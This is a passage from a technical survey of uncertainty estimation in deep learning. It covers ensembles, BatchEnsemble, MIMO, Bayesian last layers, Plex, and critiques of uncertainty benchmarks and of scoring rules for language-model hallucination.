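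Averaging also improves the Brier score. If the picture shows a cat, the squared errors of the two networks are 0.0025 and 0.4225, an average of 0.2125, while the ensemble's is 0.1225. If it doesn't, the average is 0.5125 and the ensemble's error is 0.4225. The improvement is 0.09 in both cases, which is the variance of the two predictions.

The drawback is the cost, which grows with every member. The group tried to keep the disagreement while sharing most of the network.

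Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, built on BatchEnsemble, the design by Wen, Tran and Ba. All members share one weight matrix, W. Each member i has two vectors of its own, rᵢ and sᵢ, and multiplies every entry of W by one number from each:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

The circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. If a shared weight is 0.5, a member with the factors 1.2 and 0.9 uses 0.54 instead, and a member with the factors 0.8 and 1.1 uses 0.44. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. A deep ensemble would add another million for each new member, while this method adds only 2,000 numbers.

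Rank-1 networks extend this by keeping a probability distribution over the vectors. If each entry has a bell curve, the network stores its center and width, which doubles the 2,000 numbers to 4,000. The Bayesian part of the model is then small enough to train on large datasets, where ordinary variational inference had struggled. With several members, the model can also cover several separate groups of good settings, which a single bell curve can't do.

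For ResNet-50, a larger network for ImageNet, a mixture of ten members needed 0.4% more memory. Dusenberry and colleagues reported the best accuracy, likelihood and calibration at the time on ImageNet, CIFAR and a set of hospital records, including shifted versions of the data. The method mostly saves memory, because each member still has to process the input.

MIMO, short for "multi-input multi-output", also saves time. Marton Havasi and colleagues, including Snoek, described it in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*. With three subnetworks, training works as follows:

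1. The network receives three unrelated pictures at once.
2. It has three outputs, and each must give the label of one particular picture.
3. The other two pictures are no help with that label, so training pushes each output to rely on its own path through the network.

To make a prediction, the network receives three copies of the same picture and averages its three answers. Only the first and last layers have to be larger, and one run produces the whole ensemble's prediction. Havasi and colleagues found that the subnetworks behaved like separately trained ones and that accuracy and robustness improved with almost no extra computation. The method needs spare capacity because all the subnetworks have to fit into a network built for one.

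Wenzel, Snoek, Tran and Jenatton instead used more computation in training to get more varied ensemble members. The members of their hyper-deep ensembles differ in their training settings as well as their starting weights. The procedure tries many settings at random, retrains the promising ones from several starting points, and picks the combination that performs best on held-out data.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2021), again including Snoek, reported in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* that ensembles could become underconfident when their members had trained on blended pictures. Blending two pictures and their labels makes each network less confident, and averaging the networks' predictions lowers confidence further. For example, if each member is right 80% of the time and 80% confident, the ensemble may be right 83% of the time but only 75% confident.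 To fix this, the researchers blended pictures only for classes on which the model was still overconfident.

### Would one larger network do?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) questioned whether ensembles offer anything that a better single network does not. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network of a related design. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set with the same classes. The ensemble and the larger network also tended to improve on the same pictures, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

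The usual argument for ensembles is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar data. Abe and colleagues confirmed this, but found that the members' individual uncertainty accounted for nearly all of the increase. The difference in disagreement almost disappeared when they compared images on which individual members were equally uncertain.

They also used 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models to test how well performance on ordinary data predicts performance on shifted data. Ensembles, MIMO and BatchEnsemble all followed the same trend as single networks, for both accuracy and the Brier score. On this account, ensembles do better on shifted data because they do better on ordinary data.

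This seems to conflict with the 2019 test, in which doubling a network's filters brought no benefit under stronger corruption. But Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble on ordinary data, and they acknowledge that such a network is not always easy to train. Their shifted pictures also belonged to known classes, so we can learn little from the study about inputs that fit no class. Ensembles remain a dependable way to improve an existing network, and the group continued to use a form of ensembling that takes little extra compute in Plex, its large pretrained models of 2022. Still, the results from Abe and colleagues undercut the idea that disagreement between members is a special source of robustness.

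### Snoek's return to the last layer

Snoek has since gone back to a cheaper Bayesian approach. In 2015 he and colleagues had used a network with a Bayesian last layer for Bayesian optimization. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) revived the design in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of features, φ, and only the weights that turn those features into an answer have a distribution. For predicting a number, with Σ as the covariance of these weights and σ² as the noise in the data, the variance of the prediction is:

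φᵀΣφ + σ²

Suppose a model has two features whose weights are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.01 and 0.25, and σ² is 0.04. The prediction for an input with features (1, 0) has a variance of 0.05, and the prediction for (0, 1) has a variance of 0.29. The second prediction is less certain because the training data determined the second weight less precisely.

The last-layer variational method that did badly in 2019 drew random weights during training and prediction, and treated the weights as independent. The 2024 version replaces the random draws with a formula, so training is less noisy and a prediction takes one run of the network. It can also model how the weights vary together. Harrison, Willes and Snoek reported that it beat their baselines on accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Like the 2019 methods, it depends on the features from the earlier layers.

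Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues, including Snoek, applied the method in *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training* (2025). Their algorithm updates the last layer directly after most new trials and retrains the whole network only when needed. On established tests, it matched well-tuned Gaussian processes, the standard choice for Bayesian optimization, and it beat them on problems whose inputs interact in complicated ways.

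## Shared benchmarks and the case against relying on them

By 2021 the group and its collaborators had so many methods that comparing them required a separate project. Nado and colleagues built Uncertainty Baselines because each paper came with its own code and way of running experiments, which made results hard to reproduce and harder to compare. They shared the worry raised in "Winner's Curse?" that poorly tuned baselines make new methods look better than they are. They also wrote that earlier benchmark code, including that from the group's 2019 comparison, was in practice unmaintained.

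### How an experiment runs through the library

When the paper came out, the library held 83 baselines covering 19 methods and nine tasks, with at least five metrics per task. The paper lists twelve methods for ImageNet but only four for retinal scans and one for MNIST.

To test MIMO on CIFAR-10, a researcher runs a training script that contains the whole training procedure. The script uses one module to load the photographs and another to build the network. The researcher can change the settings from the command line, and the defaults reproduce the best known result. The script saves the trained network, and a separate library called Robustness Metrics then scores it on ordinary and shifted data.

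Each script stands alone so that a researcher can copy it, change one part and run it without learning a new framework. The scripts therefore repeat code, and a correction to one doesn't reach the others. For the retinal scans, Nado and colleagues ran 50 tuning trials over a wide range of settings, then 50 over a narrower range around the best ones. They also published this tuning, so anyone who adds a method can give it the same amount.

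The library's influence outside Google shows most clearly in the design of later benchmarks. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022), in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, modeled their tests on the library but wrote their own code in PyTorch, because most of Google's code used TensorFlow. They gave image classifiers a second training task, such as putting shuffled pieces of a picture in order. This puzzle task raised accuracy from 66% to 71% and lowered ECE from 0.286 to 0.241 on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, but it made both worse on corrupted MNIST digits.

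Google researchers were still extending the library in July 2022, when they released the code for Plex as part of it.

### Plex and a broader definition of reliability

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, conceded that earlier research had focused on narrow settings, and gave as an example accuracy and calibration error on ImageNet and its corrupted versions. They cited the 2019 comparison for this. Their own definition of reliability has three areas, which they tested with ten types of task:

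| Area | Task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Uncertainty | Selective prediction | Performance when the model may pass on its least certain cases |
| Uncertainty | Open set recognition | Whether the model can pick out inputs that fit no class |
| Uncertainty | Label uncertainty | Whether its probabilities match the disagreement among human labelers |
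| Robust generalization | In-distribution generalization | Predictions on new data of the training kind |
| Robust generalization | Covariate shift | Predictions when the inputs change but the classes don't |
| Robust generalization | Subpopulation shift | Predictions for groups that were rare or absent in training |
| Adaptation | Active learning | Accuracy when the model chooses which examples people label |
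| Adaptation | Few-shot learning | Accuracy after a few examples per class |
| Adaptation | Few-shot uncertainty | Calibration and open set recognition after a few examples per class |

The tasks use 40 datasets, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for testing on shifted data. One model has to do all the image tasks or all the text tasks, without special scoring rules for each task.

Plex starts from a large pretrained network, the Vision Transformer for images or T5 for text. It adds BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, to some of the later layers and replaces the last layer. In the image version, the new last layer models how noisy the labels are for each input. The text version uses a Gaussian process, which becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training examples. The team found that BatchEnsemble worked best when they used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning,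 while the new last layers did about as well when added only for fine-tuning. For text, they lacked the computing power to repeat the pretraining, so they made every change during fine-tuning.

Snoek had a supporting role in Plex. According to the paper's list of contributions, he helped with direction, narrative, getting resources, writing, editing, aggregating results and making plots. Tran conceived the project and led the writing and the design of the experiments, and Jeremiah Liu led the work on language.

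### What pretraining contributed

The contribution of each part of Plex is clearest on the retinal scans. Neil Band and colleagues at Oxford and Google built this benchmark in 2021 around a real medical task, detecting eye disease caused by diabetes. One test uses scans from different equipment and a different group of patients than the training data. Another uses scans that show more severe disease than any in the training data.

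These are the results for the change of equipment and patients. Negative log-likelihood penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability, so lower is better:

| Model | Accuracy, familiar scans | Accuracy, shifted scans | Negative log-likelihood, shifted scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble, no pretraining | 91.6% | 87.6% | 0.92 |
| Best single model, no pretraining | 90.9% | 86.8% | 1.07 |
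| Pretrained on ImageNet-21K, no added parts | 89.8% | 87.2% | 0.59 |
| Plex, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 88.4% | 0.44 |
| Pretrained on JFT, no added parts | 88.7% | 85.5% | 0.49 |
| Plex, pretrained on JFT | 90.0% | 88.8% | 0.45 |

ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, and JFT is Google's internal collection of web images. Pretraining didn't help on familiar scans, and Tran and colleagues suggest this is because retinas look too different from web photographs. On shifted scans, the pretrained networks without added parts were less accurate than the ensemble, but their probabilities were much better. The models without pretraining did worse than a forecaster who gave every scan a 50% chance of disease, which would score 0.69.

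The added parts raised accuracy on the shifted scans by 1.2 points with one pretraining dataset and 3.3 with the other. That comparison is fairly well controlled. The comparison with models trained from scratch is harder to interpret because those were ResNet-50s and the pretrained models were Transformers, so some of the better likelihood may come from the architecture.

For selective prediction, the team measured accuracy on the scans that the model did not refer to a doctor. Averaged over all referral rates, Plex scored 96.9% on the more severe cases, against 94.4% for the same pretrained network without added parts. But the label-noise layer alone also scored 96.9%, and it beat Plex by 91.2% to 90.4% on scans from new equipment and patients. In that second test, no model's accuracy rose consistently as more scans were referred. Past a certain point, the models were underconfident about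 correct answers and overconfident about mistakes.

Pretraining mattered more in active learning. When Plex was pretrained on JFT, labeling the ImageNet pictures with its least certain predictions matched the best accuracy from random selection with about 36% fewer labels. Without pretraining, selecting uncertain pictures was no better than selecting at random.

Across all the image tasks, the network's loss on its JFT pretraining data correlated at −0.98 with its overall reliability score. For the uncertainty tasks alone, the correlation was −0.76, and calibration was only weakly related to pretraining performance. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how well a network predicts in general. Larger single models also tended to beat ensembles of four smaller ones for similar computation, which is consistent with the finding by Abe and colleagues that a better single network can match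 an ensemble.

Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) stressed in their summary for a general audience, *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, that Plex set new records on many of the 40 datasets. It did, but the retinal results suggest that a user with one task may do as well with one of Plex's parts.

### Artificial corruption and natural change

Much of the group's earlier evidence on robustness comes from artificially corrupted images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network's robustness to such images predicts its robustness to natural changes. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions.

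A better network usually does better on every test, so they measured what they call effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy expected from the score on ordinary data

A network has an effective robustness of 2 points if it scores 70% on a shifted set when networks with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures usually score 68%. Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that three of them had helped to collect by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, with robustness to corruption. The correlation was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Training on much more data helped somewhat, but the best model trained this way only reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

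This is strong evidence against treating corrupted pictures as a stand-in for natural change, but it concerns accuracy and doesn't show whether the ranking of methods by calibration would also fail to hold. Taori and colleagues defend artificial corruptions as a starting point because researchers can define them precisely and apply them to any image. The Google group also broadened its tests in Plex, which includes ImageNetV2, video frames and the retinal scans.

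Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, came closer to testing the group's conclusions. They objected that Nado and colleagues had used mostly artificial shifts, so they used data with natural ones, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations and satellite images from later years. For convolutional networks, the older type of image network that the group used in 2019, ensembles were clearly more accurate and better calibrated than single models. The group's main recommendation from 2019, to use ensembles, therefore still holds for natural images.

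When Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments and predict review scores, ensembles were no more accurate than single models. They suspect that the ensemble members stayed too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of their image ensembles also started from shared weights and still helped. Tran and colleagues did get gains on text from ensembles of T5 models, especially with a Gaussian process as the last layer, so the failure may be specific to DistilBERT or to these tasks.

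### What the scores can miss

Calibration scores can also be misleading on ordinary data. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that ECE is a biased estimate of the true calibration error, and that the bias can differ between models, so a small gap between two methods may come from the measurement. When they tried a refined version of ECE, the ranking of methods changed with the number of groups and the cutoff for ignoring small probabilities.

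They also reject a common test of whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because each model makes different mistakes and so the test differs from model to model. When Tran and colleagues used this test two years later, the largest Plex model scored 89.2% on CIFAR-10, against 93.6% for the two smaller ones. The lower score doesn't show that the largest model's confidence is less useful, since a very accurate model makes few mistakes and those may be the hardest to spot.

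Ashukha and colleagues recommend applying temperature scaling to every method before comparing likelihoods. They fit the temperature on one half of the test data, score the other half, swap the halves, and repeat this with five random splits. On ImageNet, averaging over randomly cropped copies of each picture made an ensemble's likelihood look worse before scaling and better after it.

Ashukha and colleagues studied only ordinary data, and their remedy works there. In the 2019 comparison, temperature scaling was less dependable under shift, so a user who expects shift also needs to know how a method performs under it. Ashukha and colleagues still agree with the 2019 study that small deep ensembles beat dropout and variational inference.

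*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) raises a more basic objection, that these benchmarks score one prediction at a time. It gives the example of two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which, and heads and tails are equally likely. For a single flip, the right forecast for both coins is 50% heads. For two flips, the chance of two heads is 25% with the fair coin and 50% with the other.

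The difference matters to someone who wants as many heads as possible in ten flips. The fair coin gives five on average. A better plan is to flip the unknown coin once, keep it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. This gives ten heads half the time and an average of 4.5 the other half, for an overall average of 7.25. Forecasts of single flips alone are not enough to identify this plan.

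Osband and colleagues trained small networks on artificial classification problems and measured the error in the networks' forecasts for one input and for ten inputs together. An ensemble did about as well as a single network on both, with errors of 1.356 and 1.367 for ten inputs. When they added a fixed random function to each member, which keeps the members different where data are scarce, the error for ten inputs fell to 1.015 and the error for one input hardly changed. In a test that required a series of choices, success correlated with the error for ten inputs but not significantly with the error for one.

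The problems had only two input variables, and the networks closely resembled the ones that had generated the data. That may be why the methods performed so similarly on single predictions, when they had differed on photographs. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) accepts that single predictions are enough for some applications, but argues that they fail when a system must choose a combination of items or learn from a series of choices. They are enough for a clinic that screens patients independently, but not for Bayesian optimization. Snoek had compared methods directly on sequential choices in 2018, so the gap was more in the later benchmarks than in his own research.

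### How the choice of tasks picks the winner

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, most of them also at Google, argue that a method can win on a benchmark because the tasks happen to suit it. They compared the scores of more than 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. When they ranked the models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, six different models came first at least once. The order of the top three varied even more, with almost 60 different results.

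They add that an average score favors all-rounders, although a user may need a model that is excellent at one thing. This objection applies to Plex, whose overall score averages 139 measurements for images and 54 for text. On toxic comments, for example, ordinary dropout beat the full Plex design, so the average would be a poor guide for a company that wants to filter comments.

Dehghani and colleagues didn't study uncertainty benchmarks, and they credit shared benchmarks with much of the progress in machine learning. Tran and colleagues also published results for individual tasks, so readers can ignore the average. A sensible reader would look up the tasks closest to their own and give the overall winner little weight.

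### Measuring when language models guess

The choice of scoring rule is now debated for language models, which can reply that they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most benchmarks encourage bluffing because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess can only help. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

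Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge to measure the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. The firm tests finished models, so it does not test ensembles or the parts of Plex.

A model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets five wrong and declines five. Its rate is 50% (5 of the 10 questions it didn't get right). Another gets 40 right, gets six wrong and declines 54, so its rate is 10% (6 of 60). The rate also ignores how confident each answer sounded, so it can't replace a test of calibration.
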